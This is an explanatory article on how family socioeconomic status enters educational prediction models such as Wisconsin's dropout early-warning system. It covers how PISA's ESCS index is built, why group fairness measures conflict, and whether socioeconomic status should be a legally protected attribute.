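# Socioeconomic status as a sensitive attribute in educational data: legitimate inputs and proxies

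## How student outcomes are predicted from family and school data

Schools, universities and education ministries use statistical models to predict whether individual students will pass a course or drop out, and what mark they will get in a final exam. The models mostly use school records such as attendance and past grades. Many also use facts about the student's home, such as the parents' education, their jobs, or whether the household has an internet connection. These facts describe socioeconomic status (SES), a family's position in income or wealth, education and occupation. They can improve predictions because students from better-off families do better at school on average, but they also reveal how well off a particular family is.

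One common use is the early-warning system, a model that flags students likely to fail or drop out so that staff can intervene. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that 52% of respondents to a US Department of Education survey said they had some version of one in 2014–15. Ten years later, 62% of US public schools used a universal screening tool to identify at-risk students from student-level data, according to a federal survey reported in Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025). The survey questions differed, so the two figures don't show a trend, but they indicate how common these tools are.

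### From old records to a decision

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012 to estimate how likely each middle-school student was to finish high school on time.

A prediction model is trained on students whose outcomes are already known. To score the eighth-graders of 2020–21 with its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction used the records of students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because it already knew which of them had graduated on time. On-time graduation is the label, the outcome the model is trained to predict, and the model's inputs are its features. DEWS had more than 40 features. Perdomo and colleagues list attendance, suspensions, test scores, changes of school, race, gender and disability among the features, along with whether the student qualified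 for free or reduced-price lunch, which depends on whether household income falls below a line tied to the federal poverty level. The department's guide for districts, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, lists each of the school records but describes the rest only as "a combination of student demographic attributes".

A learning algorithm then searches the old records for a rule that predicts the label from the features with as few errors as possible. DEWS combined many decision trees, each a chain of questions about the features (did the student change schools last year? was attendance above a certain level?). Nobody writes the rule by hand or specifies why a feature helps. If students on free lunch graduated less often in the old records, and the other features didn't fully account for the difference, the rule will tend to use lunch status.

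The rule gives each current student a score. In DEWS, scores ran from 0 to 100, and the department told schools that a student with a score of 60 resembled earlier students of whom 60% had graduated on schedule. DEWS then assigned a risk category by comparing the score with a statewide threshold of 78.5, allowing for a margin of error of about 3 points for most students. A student who scored 74 was high risk because even 77 is below the threshold. A student who scored 77 was moderate risk because the range from 74 to 80 includes the threshold, and one who scored 83 was low risk. The department chose 78.5 to put a workable number of students in each category, and schools could set their own threshold. DEWS classified about 11% of students as high risk each year and 6% as moderate risk.

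In the last step, people use the model's predictions to decide what to do. Counsellors used the categories to sort each new intake. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department recommended starting with the high-risk students but did not require it, and it gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on a score. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's leaflet *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* compares a flag to a car's "check engine" light.

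DEWS predicted on-time graduation fairly well. Nearly 97% of the students it rated low risk graduated on time, against 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. Given one student who would graduate on time and one who wouldn't, the score ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Even in the high-risk group, most students graduated. It is much less clear whether the labels helped students. Perdomo and colleagues compared otherwise similar students just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk, and estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the true effect may be zero.

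Wisconsin withdrew the scores in October 2023. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause while it looked for tools that better met schools' needs. Massachusetts still runs a comparable system, which predicts different outcomes at different ages, from reading results in third grade to persistence in college. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Understanding the 2027 EWIS Data* lists attendance, suspensions, course results and test scores among the features. The list also includes the student's status under Title I, the federal programme that sends money to schools with many low-income children. Massachusetts therefore uses a feature related to family income, but not family income itself, which Wisconsin had included.

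### What 12% of variation means for one student

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, provides the broadest current measure of how closely results follow family background. The OECD reports that the 2025 round covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. PISA's index of economic, social and cultural status (ESCS) combines parents' education and occupation with possessions in the home. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, ESCS accounted for 12% of the variation in science scores within a country, on average across OECD countries. Students in the top quarter of the index in their own country scored 85 points more than those in the bottom quarter. For comparison, 15-year-olds typically gain about 20 points in a year of schooling.

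The 85-point and 12% figures describe the same data, although the first sounds large and the second small. "Variation" here means variance, a measure of spread. It equals the average squared error of a forecaster who guesses the national average for every student. If the forecaster instead bases each guess on the student's ESCS, the average squared error falls by 12%.

Measured in points, ESCS improves predictions of science scores only modestly. The OECD puts the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles in science at 258 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 100 if scores are normally distributed. That is the typical error of a forecast made with no information about the student. Using ESCS reduces it to 100 × √0.88, or about 94 points, which is still larger than the whole gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students.

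The gap looks so large because it compares averages, in which individual differences cancel out. On the same bell-curve assumption, a randomly chosen disadvantaged student will score higher than a randomly chosen advantaged student about one time in four. Among disadvantaged students, 12% reached the top quarter of science scores in their own country, compared with the 25% expected if background made no difference.

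About 37% of disadvantaged students were low performers in science, against 12% of advantaged students. A school system that used family background alone and flagged every disadvantaged student would therefore be wrong about 63% of those it flagged. It would also miss most low performers, who made up about a quarter of all students, because only a little over a third of them were in the disadvantaged quarter.

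Still, a threefold difference in risk is useful for forecasting, and models get much of their accuracy by combining modest predictors. The predictive value of socioeconomic status varies by country and over time. In the country table of OECD's *Executive Summary*, it explains from 0.2% of variation in Kenya to 37.8% in Zambia, with the United States at 11.0%. The OECD-average gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students narrowed by 13 points between 2022 and 2025, mostly because advantaged students did worse. A model trained like DEWS, on students who sat in the same classrooms five or more years earlier, would keep applying the older, steeper relationship for some time.

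### The two public datasets

Few outsiders can get records like Wisconsin's, so much of the research relies on public datasets. Two appear throughout the literature on SES, and *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (Kim and Kim, 2025) describes both.

The Portuguese data come from two secondary schools in 2005–06. One file covers 395 students of mathematics and the other 649 students of Portuguese, and the usual label is the final grade. The variables include each parent's education and job, whether the student has internet access at home, study habits, and leisure. They describe family circumstances about as directly as public data gets. However, the sample is small and covers only two schools. It is also old, and home internet access may have been a stronger indicator of a household's circumstances then than it is now.

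The Open University data are larger, but their background information is coarser. They cover 32,593 student records from seven courses at the British distance-learning university in 2013–14, and the label is the final result. They include nothing about parents. The main background variable is the deprivation band of the student's home area, taken from the Index of Multiple Deprivation, an official ranking of neighbourhoods, so a well-paid student in a poor district gets the poor district's band. The file also records the student's own highest qualification, which for an adult learner is partly background and partly achievement.

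Researchers who use these files must choose which variable to treat as the sensitive attribute, the personal characteristic whose influence they want to check or restrict. Kim and Kim chose gender for the Portuguese data and disability for the Open University data. The files also included parental education and the deprivation band, but Kim and Kim did not audit the models for them.

### Four measures of group fairness, and why they conflict

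Kim and Kim note that most research on fairness in education concerns group fairness, or whether a model treats groups of students alike on average. This research mostly uses four measures, which can be applied, for example, to an early-warning system that flags students predicted to fail an exam.

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags. Recall is the share it flags among the students who fail, and the false positive rate is the share it flags among those who pass. A model is calibrated across groups if, among students with the same score, the same proportion fail in each group. If the model's only outputs are "flagged" and "not flagged", rich and poor students who are flagged must fail at the same rate, and so must rich and poor students who are not flagged. In computer science, equal selection rates across groups are known as demographic parity, equal recall as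 equal opportunity, and equal recall together with equal false positive rates as equalized odds.

Suppose 10 of 100 richer students fail, compared with 40 of 100 poorer students. This gap is slightly larger than the one in PISA's low-performer rates.

| | 100 richer students | 100 poorer students |
|---|---|---|
| Students who fail | 10 | 40 |
| Flagged, and fail | 8 | 32 |
| Flagged, but pass | 9 | 6 |
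| Selection rate | 17% | 38% |
| Recall | 80% (8 of 10) | 80% (32 of 40) |
| False positive rate | 10% (9 of 90) | 10% (6 of 60) |
| Calibration: share of flagged students who fail | 47% (8 of 17) | 84% (32 of 38) |

This model has the same recall and false positive rate for richer and poorer students. But it flags more than twice as many poorer students as richer ones, and most of its flags on richer students are wrong.

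Suppose 10 richer students and 40 poorer students are going to fail, and the school insists on flagging 25 students from each group. At least 15 of the flags for richer students will be false alarms, and at least 15 of the poorer students who are going to fail won't be flagged, even if the model ranks every student perfectly.

Or suppose the school wants flagged students to be equally likely to fail in both groups. It could raise the threshold for richer students until it flags only those with the highest predicted risk, say 6 students, of whom 5 (83%) fail. Recall for richer students then drops from 80% to 50%, because three failing students who were flagged before no longer are.

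The general reason fits on one line. For any group,

odds that a flagged student fails = odds that any student fails × (recall ÷ false positive rate).

In the table, recall divided by the false positive rate is 8 for both groups. The starting odds are 1 to 9 for richer students and 2 to 3 for poorer students. Multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 9 and 16 to 3, which are the 47% and 84% in the last row. When the ratio is the same for both groups but the starting odds differ, these percentages have to differ too. The only useful exception is a model with no false positives. Even a flawless model would flag 10 richer students and 40 poorer ones, so the selection rates would still be unequal. Better data or a better algorithm can reduce the errors, but as long as the groups fail at different rates, somebody has to choose which measure matters most.

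Real systems can also be miscalibrated when better calibration is achievable. Perdomo and colleagues found that DEWS scores were too low: students graduated more often than the scores implied. The error was larger for White students than for non-White students. White students with a score of about 35 and non-White students with a score of about 60 both graduated roughly 80% of the time. A school that helped students in order from the lowest score up would therefore have reached White students before non-White students at equal risk. The same pattern appeared between students who did not qualify for free or reduced-price lunch and those who did, so this ordering tended to prioritize better-off students. DEWS already used lunch status as a feature, so including family income bracket in a model does not guarantee that a given score corresponds to the same chance of graduating for rich and poor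 students.

An auditor could calculate all four measures without knowing which features a model uses, so the measures can't determine which features it may use. For example, two students might have the same grades and attendance, but only the first has internet access at home. If students without access failed more often in past records, a model that uses this feature will probably rate the second student as higher risk, and its forecasts will be somewhat more accurate. But the feature also reveals something about family income, because some families can't afford a connection, which raises the question of whether the model may use it.

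## What measures of socioeconomic status contain

The OECD calculates a student's SES in PISA partly from answers about home internet access, the number of books in the home and the number of laptops. A model that receives these features therefore receives components of SES itself, even if its data has no column labeled SES.

### Calculating the index for one student

For the 2022 round, the OECD calculated all three components of the ESCS from a questionnaire that the students filled in themselves.

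For education, students reported each parent's qualifications. The OECD took the higher of the two and converted it into years of schooling, using the same conversion for every country. For occupation, students typed in what each parent did for a living. Coders matched the answers to an international list of occupations, each with a status score, and the OECD again kept the higher score. The home possessions scale combines answers about possessions such as cars and books into a single number. It stands in for family wealth, which PISA doesn't measure directly.

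Because the components are in different units, the OECD standardised each one by subtracting the average for OECD students and dividing by the standard deviation. It then averaged the three with equal weight and rescaled the result so the average OECD student scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

Mina is an invented student whose father has a master's degree from abroad and drives a taxi. Her mother finished secondary school and works as a receptionist. The averages and standard deviations in the table are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

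| Component | Mina's value | OECD average | Standard deviation | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' education | 17 years (father) | 14 | 3 | +1.0 |
| Occupational status | 40 (mother) | 50 | 20 | −0.5 |
| Home possessions | −0.8 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |

The average of the last column is (1.0 − 0.5 − 0.8) ÷ 3 = −0.1. These averages vary less between students than the components do, because many students score high on one component and near the middle on another. If the standard deviation of the averages is 0.8, Mina's final score is −0.1 ÷ 0.8, or about −0.13. A classmate whose parents have average schooling and average jobs, and whose home possessions are slightly below average (−0.3), would get the same score, although a scholarship committee might judge the two families differently.

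If Mina had skipped the questions about her parents' jobs, the OECD would have predicted the missing component from the other two by regression and added a random amount. If the regression predicted +0.3, her score before the random amount would be (1.0 + 0.3 − 0.8) ÷ 3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.2. Education and possessions predict occupation only loosely, so the random amount has to be large. A draw of −0.9 would make her final score about −0.2, and a draw of +0.9 would make it about 0.6. Adding the random amount keeps the spread of scores realistic when the OECD calculates results for a whole country, but it is noise for a model that predicts one student's grade. If Mina had left out two of the three components, she would have had no ESCS score at all.

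### What changed in 2025

The OECD calculated the ESCS index differently in 2025. According to the national report for England, Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment and UCL Institute of Education's *PISA 2025* (2026), the index still has the same three components, but the exact changes to the method were not available when the report was written. The report therefore does not compare the 2025 results by ESCS with earlier rounds. The OECD did make such comparisons, including the 13-point narrowing of the science gap since 2022. Unless it rescored the 2022 students with the new method, some of that narrowing could come from the change in the index.

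Revisions like this are hard to avoid, because a list of possessions that separated rich from poor homes in 2000 may not do so now. But every change to the list makes old and new scores harder to compare. An OECD review, *The measurement of socio-economic status in PISA*, names continuity over time and keeping up with changes in society among the goals that conflict.

The American version of the student questionnaire in the National Center for Education Statistics' *PISA 2025 Questionnaire* (2023) puts all of the following questions in the ESCS module.

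| Topic | What students report |
|---|---|
| Books | The number at home, in seven bands from none to more than 500 |
| Computers | Whether they have a computer they can use for schoolwork, and whether they have educational software or apps; how many desktops, laptops and tablets the home has |
| Phones | Whether they have their own phone with internet access |
| Internet | Whether the home has internet access, not counting smartphones |
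| Other screens | How many televisions and e-book readers the home has |

Students also report how many cars, bathrooms and musical instruments their homes have. Each country can add up to six items, and the American ones include a swimming pool or hot tub, a streaming subscription and domestic workers.

A student who says they have no internet at home may come from a family that can't afford it or one that doesn't want it. PISA 2025 added questions that distinguish between these reasons. For example, students who lack new clothes, board games or two pairs of properly fitting shoes choose between "cannot afford it" and "other reason", and only the first answer counts as deprivation.

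The OECD used such answers for a separate indicator of deprivation. In the bottom quarter of the ESCS, 12% of students reported material deprivation, such as lacking proper shoes, and 14% reported social deprivation, such as being unable to pay for leisure activities, so at least 74% reported neither. Most of the students that PISA calls disadvantaged therefore rank low within their own country but do not lack the things this indicator covers. On average across participating countries, students with material deprivation scored 64 points lower in science than students without it.

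### Removing the index but keeping its parts

Researchers build measures of socioeconomic status (SES) from features such as parents' education, laptops and internet access. A model that drops an SES index but keeps these features therefore still uses components of SES. By contrast, if a school removes sex from its model, features such as the choice of optional subjects may still reveal a student's sex, but they aren't part of what sex is.

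The correlations between the components show how much of the index's information would remain if one were removed. Eriksson, Lindvall and colleagues (2021), in *Socioeconomic Status as a Multidimensional Predictor of Student Achievement in 77 Societies*, split PISA's index of economic, social and cultural status (ESCS) into six parts, using 2018 data on almost 600,000 students. In the average society, parents' education correlated at 0.46 with parents' occupation and 0.28 with wealth possessions such as cars, and occupation correlated at 0.30 with wealth possessions.

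If wealth possessions stand for the whole third component, the index is, apart from rescaling, the sum of three standardised variables. The variance of the sum is 3 + 2 × (0.46 + 0.28 + 0.30) = 5.08, and its covariance with parents' education is 1 + 0.46 + 0.28 = 1.74. Education alone accounts for 1.74² ÷ 5.08, or about 60%, of the variation in the index. By the same calculation, education and occupation together account for about 83%. The Portuguese school data include both parents' education and both parents' jobs, so adding an ESCS-style index to that file and then deleting it would hide very little.

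A single possession reveals much less. Home internet access is part of the measure, but only as one yes-or-no answer within one of the three components. Where nearly every home has a connection, it distinguishes only the few that don't, so a model could learn little about most families from it.

### Signs of status or parts of it

In a reading test, the ability being measured causes the right answers, so the test-maker can replace one question with another of the same kind and still measure the same ability. Statisticians call this a reflective measure. The cost of a shopping basket is a formative measure. It is the sum of the prices and does not cause them, so removing the milk changes the total.

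The ESCS mixes the two. Its home possessions scale treats cars and laptops as signs of wealth because richer families are more likely to own them. But averaging possessions with education and occupation resembles the shopping basket. If Mina's father found work as an engineer, her SES would rise because his job is part of it, while his years of schooling would stay the same.

In *A Validation of the Measurement of Socioeconomic Status in PISA*, Downey (2023) argues that SES is not an attribute that an instrument could detect, and that the ESCS doesn't meet modern standards for a valid measure. He regards its three components as working definitions without proper justification. The modest correlations in Eriksson and colleagues' data fit this view, because one hidden trait behind all six parts would normally produce stronger correlations. Careless answers also weaken correlations, however.

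If SES is a hidden cause of things like internet access, then internet access is only evidence of SES, and a statistician could try to remove SES from a model by subtracting the part of the feature that reflects it and keeping the rest. If SES instead consists of things like internet access, the feature is a small piece of SES, and it isn't clear what would be left after the subtraction.

A composed measure also has no true weights. The OECD's equal weights give parents' education a third of the index. But when Eriksson and colleagues used all six parts together to predict test results, a student whose parents had one standard deviation more education, with the other parts equal, scored only 0.04 standard deviations higher in the average society. The figure was 0.20 for books at home, 0.17 for occupation, 0.08 for educational resources such as a desk, 0.03 for cultural possessions and 0.00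 for wealth possessions. The estimate for wealth possessions varied widely between societies. They predicted better results in some of the least developed societies, where the estimate reached 0.34, and slightly worse results in most others. Books predicted results most strongly in highly developed societies.

Eriksson and colleagues then built an index from books and occupation alone. With this index, the gap between the top and bottom quarters of students grew by about 11%, or 9 points, in the average society. It accounted for 15% of the variation in results, compared with 12–13% for the ESCS and 17% for all six parts with the best possible weights. They conclude that the ESCS understates how closely achievement follows family background.

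What an SES index should include depends on what it is for. Choosing components by how well they predict test scores widens the measured gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students, because the scores then help define who counts as advantaged. The number of books at home raises a similar problem. Keen readers acquire books, and students who rarely read may not notice how many are on the shelves, so their answers can partly reflect their own achievement. That is acceptable for forecasting, but an auditor comparing students from different families needs a measure that the students' own reading doesn't change. This is a reason to prefer parents' occupation, even if books help students learn.

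### Free meals, first-generation status and area deprivation

Few schools have anything as detailed as the PISA questionnaire. They use whatever their records contain, which is usually a single category.

In the United States, that category is often eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, which DEWS used. Children generally qualify for free lunch if their household income is at or below 130% of the federal poverty level, and for reduced-price lunch up to 185%. Families just above the upper limit are therefore grouped with the wealthiest. Children whose parents never apply may be recorded as better off than they are. In high-poverty schools that serve free meals to everyone, better-off students are recorded as disadvantaged if the school lists every student as eligible.

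England records eligibility for free school meals in its National Pupil Database. In 2025, 24% of pupils had been eligible that year or at some time in the previous six years. Counting earlier years includes families whose income moves above and below the eligibility threshold, but also some whose finances recovered years ago.

In the English PISA results, eligibility and the ESCS give similar gaps in science scores when the comparison is similar. Eligible pupils scored 474 and other pupils 522, a gap of 48 points. On the ESCS, the bottom quarter scored 483 and the top quarter 565, a gap of 81 points after rounding. Eligibility can seem the weaker measure because its gap compares the poorest pupils with everyone else, while the ESCS gap compares them with the richest. The average for all pupils was 516. If pupils without an ESCS score did as well as the rest, the top three quarters averaged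 (516 − 0.25 × 483) ÷ 0.75 = 527, about 44 points above the bottom quarter. This gap would be somewhat larger if the pupils without a score did worse. The two measures may still pick out different pupils.

Universities often record whether a student is first-generation, meaning that neither parent has a degree. This reduces the education component of the ESCS to yes or no. It would class Mina as advantaged because her father has a degree, and a prosperous builder's daughter as disadvantaged because the builder left school at 16. Some universities count only parents who completed a degree and others count any who enrolled, so a student whose mother dropped out of university would be first-generation at some universities but not at others.

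Area deprivation, the measure in the Open University data, describes a student's neighbourhood rather than their household. Suppose 1,000 children are divided equally among fifths of areas ranked by deprivation, and 40% of children in the most deprived fifth are poor, compared with 15% elsewhere. Then 80 poor children live in the most deprived areas and 120 live in the others. A school that counted every child from the most deprived areas as disadvantaged, and no one else, would miss 60% of poor children, and 60% of the children it counted wouldn't be poor. The measure can still be useful for deciding where to send money, since poverty is far more common in those areas.

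### Wrong and missing answers

Students also get facts about their own families wrong. Kindsiko and Roosaar (2026) collect the evidence in *PISA blindness*, a critique of how Estonia measures educational inequality. In the few countries where parents also answered a questionnaire, parents and children agreed less than half the time on items such as books and digital devices. Almost a third of students reported a different level of parental education than their parent did, with 18% reporting a lower level and 13% a higher one. For occupational status, 20% of students underestimated their parents' status and 21% overestimated it.

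Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in a national average, but each one can still put a student in the wrong group. Some errors are also systematic, because students tend to overstate their parents' education when it is low. This moves disadvantaged students into better-off groups.

Kindsiko and Roosaar found that more than 20% of students in Germany and the United Kingdom left out their parents' occupation, and that students from weaker backgrounds did so more often. In 2025, 10% of pupils in England had no ESCS score, close to the OECD average of 11%, compared with 2% in Estonia and Singapore. The Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment and UCL Institute of Education also found that English pupils selected for PISA who didn't take part were slightly more likely to have been eligible for free school meals. Analysing only complete records therefore tends to exclude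 poorer students disproportionately.

Kindsiko and Roosaar prefer government registers. They argue that possessions are a poor guide to wealth because families can buy a games console on credit. They had Statistics Estonia link parents' incomes to exam results for nearly 350 schools, which took six hours and cost €360. In 2021, mothers' average income accounted for 24% of the variation in average mathematics results between schools, and for 50% in Tallinn, the capital. In PISA 2022, home background accounted for 13% of the variation in Estonian mathematics scores, but the two researchers argue that PISA's index tends to understate the influence of home background.

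The register figures don't establish that, because they describe schools, while the PISA figure describes individual students. Suppose income accounts for only 10% of the variation in results between individual students, a fifth of the variation in income lies between schools, and everything else affecting results is spread randomly across schools. In schools with 45 students in the year, the individual differences would largely cancel out, and average income would account for about half of the variation in average results. So a figure of 50% for schools is compatible with 10% for students. A direct test would compare the register income and the reported possessions of the same families, which isn't possible with school averages. The registers do avoid errors in students' answers, and they cover 12,000 to 14,000 exam candidates a year, compared with 6,392 Estonian students in PISA 2022.

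### How the measure changes a fairness check

Suppose 100 students at a school will fail an exam, and an early-warning system flags 80 of them. An auditor wants to know whether recall is the same for disadvantaged students as for others.

| Students who will fail | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Free meals, no parent with a degree | 30 | 23 |
| Free meals, a parent with a degree | 10 | 9 |
| No free meals, no parent with a degree | 30 | 21 |
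| No free meals, a parent with a degree | 30 | 27 |

If the auditor measures disadvantage by free meals, recall is 32 out of 40 for disadvantaged students and 48 out of 60 for the others, which are both 80%, so the system passes. If the auditor uses first-generation status, recall is 44 out of 60, or 73%, for disadvantaged students and 36 out of 40, or 90%, for the others. The flags are the same in both audits, but the second shows that the system misses more than a quarter of the failing students whose parents have no degree.

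A change of cut-off can do the same. PISA normally divides students into quarters within each country, so every country has the same share of disadvantaged students, however rich it is. The OECD also publishes results by international quarters. The average Canadian student scored 0.43 on the ESCS in 2025, so a student with a score of 0 was below the Canadian average but at the OECD average. If a model works badly for students around that level, the result of an audit could depend on which side of the cut-off they fall.

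Errors in the measure usually make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose true recall is 60% for poor students and 80% for others. Among failing students, 70% of those the school's records label poor are actually poor, as are 10% of those labelled not poor. If the labelling errors are unrelated to which students the model flags, an auditor using these records will find recall of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66% in the first group and 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 80 = 78% in the second, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two shares, here 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If the measure sorted students at random, that difference would be zero and no model would show a gap.

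## Whether socioeconomic status should be a protected attribute

Socioeconomic status (SES) is a sensitive attribute because a school can compare its model's recall for poorer and better-off students at any time. It is a protected attribute only where the law forbids or limits discrimination based on it. If a model placed a student in a lower maths set partly because of her father's job, she could challenge the decision under such a law, and the school would have to justify it.

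In *Banning discrimination on grounds of socioeconomic disadvantage*, a report to the UN General Assembly, De Schutter (2022) argues that more countries should pass laws against such discrimination. For schoolchildren, the argument is that they don't choose their parents' wealth or schooling, that the disadvantage lasts, and that decisions relying on it make it worse.

### The argument for protection

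De Schutter explains that the law singled out grounds such as race and sex partly because people mostly inherit them and can't change them, and partly because the groups concerned had long faced prejudice. Children also inherit their family background and can't change, for example, their mother's qualifications. On most theories of equal opportunity, that is a reason not to disadvantage them for it. This argument is weaker for adults, whose SES partly reflects their own choices.

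One objection to protecting SES is that it isn't a fixed trait, since families move in and out of poverty. De Schutter accepts this, but replies that poverty is hard to escape and that the stigma is real while it lasts. The law also protects some things that people can change, such as religion and marriage in Britain. Some components of SES are also fairly stable. A parent's income can fall within a school year, but a parent's education rarely changes. The objection supports keeping income records up to date, but it doesn't justify leaving a child unprotected in a year when the family has no money.

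The second premise is that the disadvantage persists. De Schutter describes several ways this happens. For example, schools in poor neighbourhoods prepare children less well for work, and young people who expect employers to reject them have less reason to pursue qualifications. In a French test he cites, researchers sent employers CVs, some with signs of poverty such as an address in a temporary housing shelter, and found a net discrimination rate of 30% against applicants whose CVs showed these signs. A legal ground has never required that every member of a group stay disadvantaged, so the premise can hold even though many poor children do well and PISA's index leaves most of the variation in results unexplained.

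The third premise is that decisions based on SES compound the disadvantage. Dutch research found that teachers recommended lower levels of secondary school to low-income pupils than to richer pupils with similar test results. A prediction model can have the same effect without any prejudice. Suppose a school admits pupils to an advanced maths class if a model predicts a final mark of at least 70. In past records, pupils whose parents had degrees finished 4 marks above other pupils with the same earlier results, so the model adds 4 marks to their predictions. If two pupils would both be predicted 67 without this adjustment, the graduate's child is predicted 71 and gets a place, while the other pupil stays at 67 and doesn't. If the class raises final marks by 5, the gap between these equally prepared pupils grows from 4 marks to 9. A later model trained on such results would give parental education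 more weight.

This premise holds only for some decisions. If the school used the same predictions to give tutoring worth 5 marks to everyone below 70, the second pupil would get it and the 4-mark gap would disappear. An argument from compounding therefore supports banning the use of SES against poor students, but not banning its use in their favour.

### Thresholds, and the effect of poverty on learning

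The law often draws lines across a continuum. Income has no natural dividing line between poor and not poor, but age and disability are also matters of degree. In Britain, an impairment counts as a disability if it has a substantial and long-term effect on a person's daily activities.

Some discrimination claims can be decided without defining who counts as poor. Quebec courts have repeatedly ruled against landlords who turned away tenants because they received social assistance, and the courts only had to establish why the landlord refused. Similarly, if editing the parents' education in a student's record changes her maths set, that shows it counted against her, with no need for a national definition of poverty.

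Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage. It is harder to judge because a court has to know who belongs to the group. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers, over 80% of whom were women. The court had no difficulty deciding who was a woman, but a judge in an SES case would first have to choose a measure of SES. The result can depend on whether students are divided by free meals or by parents' education, as in the invented early-warning audit earlier.

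Legislators can make that choice in advance. According to De Schutter, Quebec's human rights commission defines "social condition" as a rank or class that others attribute to a person mainly on the basis of income, occupation and education, the same three components that researchers use. South African law defines socioeconomic status as disadvantage by poverty, low employment status, *or* few educational qualifications. Because of the "or", the master's degree held by Mina's father, the taxi driver, would not count against her claim if a court regarded his job as low status. De Schutter wants such lists to stay open so that courts can add similar circumstances. This would protect more people but make it harder for a school to know beforehand which comparisons its model must pass.

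A more serious objection to protecting SES is that it affects learning itself. Discrimination law developed around characteristics that ought to be irrelevant to a decision, such as an applicant's skin colour. Poverty is different because a child without a quiet place to work may learn less, so a model that uses SES may predict her results correctly.

Even if socioeconomic status accurately predicts educational outcomes, that doesn't settle whether it should be protected. EU law once let insurers charge men and women different premiums if reliable statistics supported the difference. The Court of Justice struck down that exception in 2011, without denying that the risks differed. Disability can also affect learning, and the law requires adjustments for it, such as extra time in an exam. De Schutter proposes a similar duty to accommodate people in poverty, for instance by recognising skills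 they have acquired without a formal diploma.

The objection justifies judging students on what they have learned. Even if poverty is the reason a student can't do algebra, an algebra test measures a skill the advanced class requires. But the objection doesn't justify marking down a student who can do algebra just because students from similar backgrounds usually can't. Economists call this statistical discrimination, where a decision-maker saves effort by applying a generalisation about a group to an individual.

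De Schutter also answers two objections about the role of courts. The first is that every society accepts some inequality, so elected politicians should decide how much. He replies that wealthy people have disproportionate influence over politics, so the poor cannot rely on the political process to protect them. The second is that markets distribute many things by ability to pay, so if income were a protected ground, any school that charged fees might seem to discriminate. De Schutter would not accept distribution by ability to pay for goods that people need to enjoy their basic rights, including education. People could still dispute which kinds of education a family may buy, but that dispute has little bearing on a state school's prediction model.

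### Whether protection would block help for poor students

If a law forbade all distinctions by SES, a rich applicant could challenge a scholarship reserved for poor applicants. Something similar happened with race in 2023, when the US Supreme Court ruled that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful, although the universities had used race to admit more students from under-represented groups.

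Legislators can avoid this by protecting only disadvantaged people. De Schutter prefers the term "socioeconomic disadvantage" to "property" or "social condition" for this reason. Poor people could bring a discrimination claim, and governments could still place heavier burdens on the rich. British law already treats disability this way, since a non-disabled person can't claim discrimination merely because a disabled person was treated better.

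Many legal systems also permit positive measures even where the law protects advantaged as well as disadvantaged people from discrimination. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 20* (2009) says that special measures are legitimate, and sometimes required, if they are reasonable, objective and proportional ways to correct actual discrimination. It also says that governments should normally end these measures once lasting equality has been achieved. India's Supreme Court upheld a rule that made private schools fill 25% of first-year places with children from weaker and disadvantaged groups. In the mid-2000s, Israel's most prestigious universities adopted preferences that took account of family finances, parental education, neighbourhood and high school.

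The three premises and these examples support one-sided protection better than a general ban on SES data. Under a one-sided rule, the school in the earlier example could use parental education to offer tutoring but not to refuse a place in the advanced class. However, places and tutoring are both limited, so choosing one student on the basis of SES leaves less for another, who may be only slightly better off. This trade-off calls for a proportionality test, which discrimination law often uses.

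### What treaties and national laws cover

International human rights law already includes much of SES, under older names. National laws vary more.

| Text | Words relevant to SES | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, Article 2(2) | "social origin", "property", "birth", "other status" | Binds states that have ratified it; the United States has not |
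| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 14 | the same four | Applies to the enjoyment of the Convention's own rights, which include education |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 21 | "social origin", "property", "birth" | Binds EU bodies, and member states only when they implement EU law |
| Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms | "social condition" | Applies in one Canadian province |
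| French law since 2016 | particular vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation | The vulnerability must be apparent or known to the person who discriminates |
| Britain's *Equality Act 2010* | none among the protected characteristics | A separate duty on inequality covers some public authorities |

*General Comment No. 20* interprets the Covenant's terms broadly. "Social origin" refers to inherited social status, "property" includes income or the lack of it, and "birth" includes descent, especially caste. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights also reads "other status" as covering a person's economic and social situation, and mentions poor people's unequal access to good education as an example of the harm such discrimination can cause.

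The same document covers indirect discrimination, giving the example of a school that requires a birth certificate for enrolment, which may exclude ethnic minorities or foreigners who never received one. By the same reasoning, a placement model that scores students lower for having no internet at home could discriminate against poor students even if parental income is not an input. A state could defend the model if the model had a legitimate aim and its effects were proportionate to that aim.

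The French law has already affected schools. The country's equality ombudsman relied on it to condemn a canteen that served different meals to children whose parents hadn't paid, and a mayor who refused to register children for school because they lived in an informal settlement. De Schutter's office found in 2020 that the equality clauses of 66 constitutions referred explicitly to economic disparities, and those of another 41 to social disparities or something similar.

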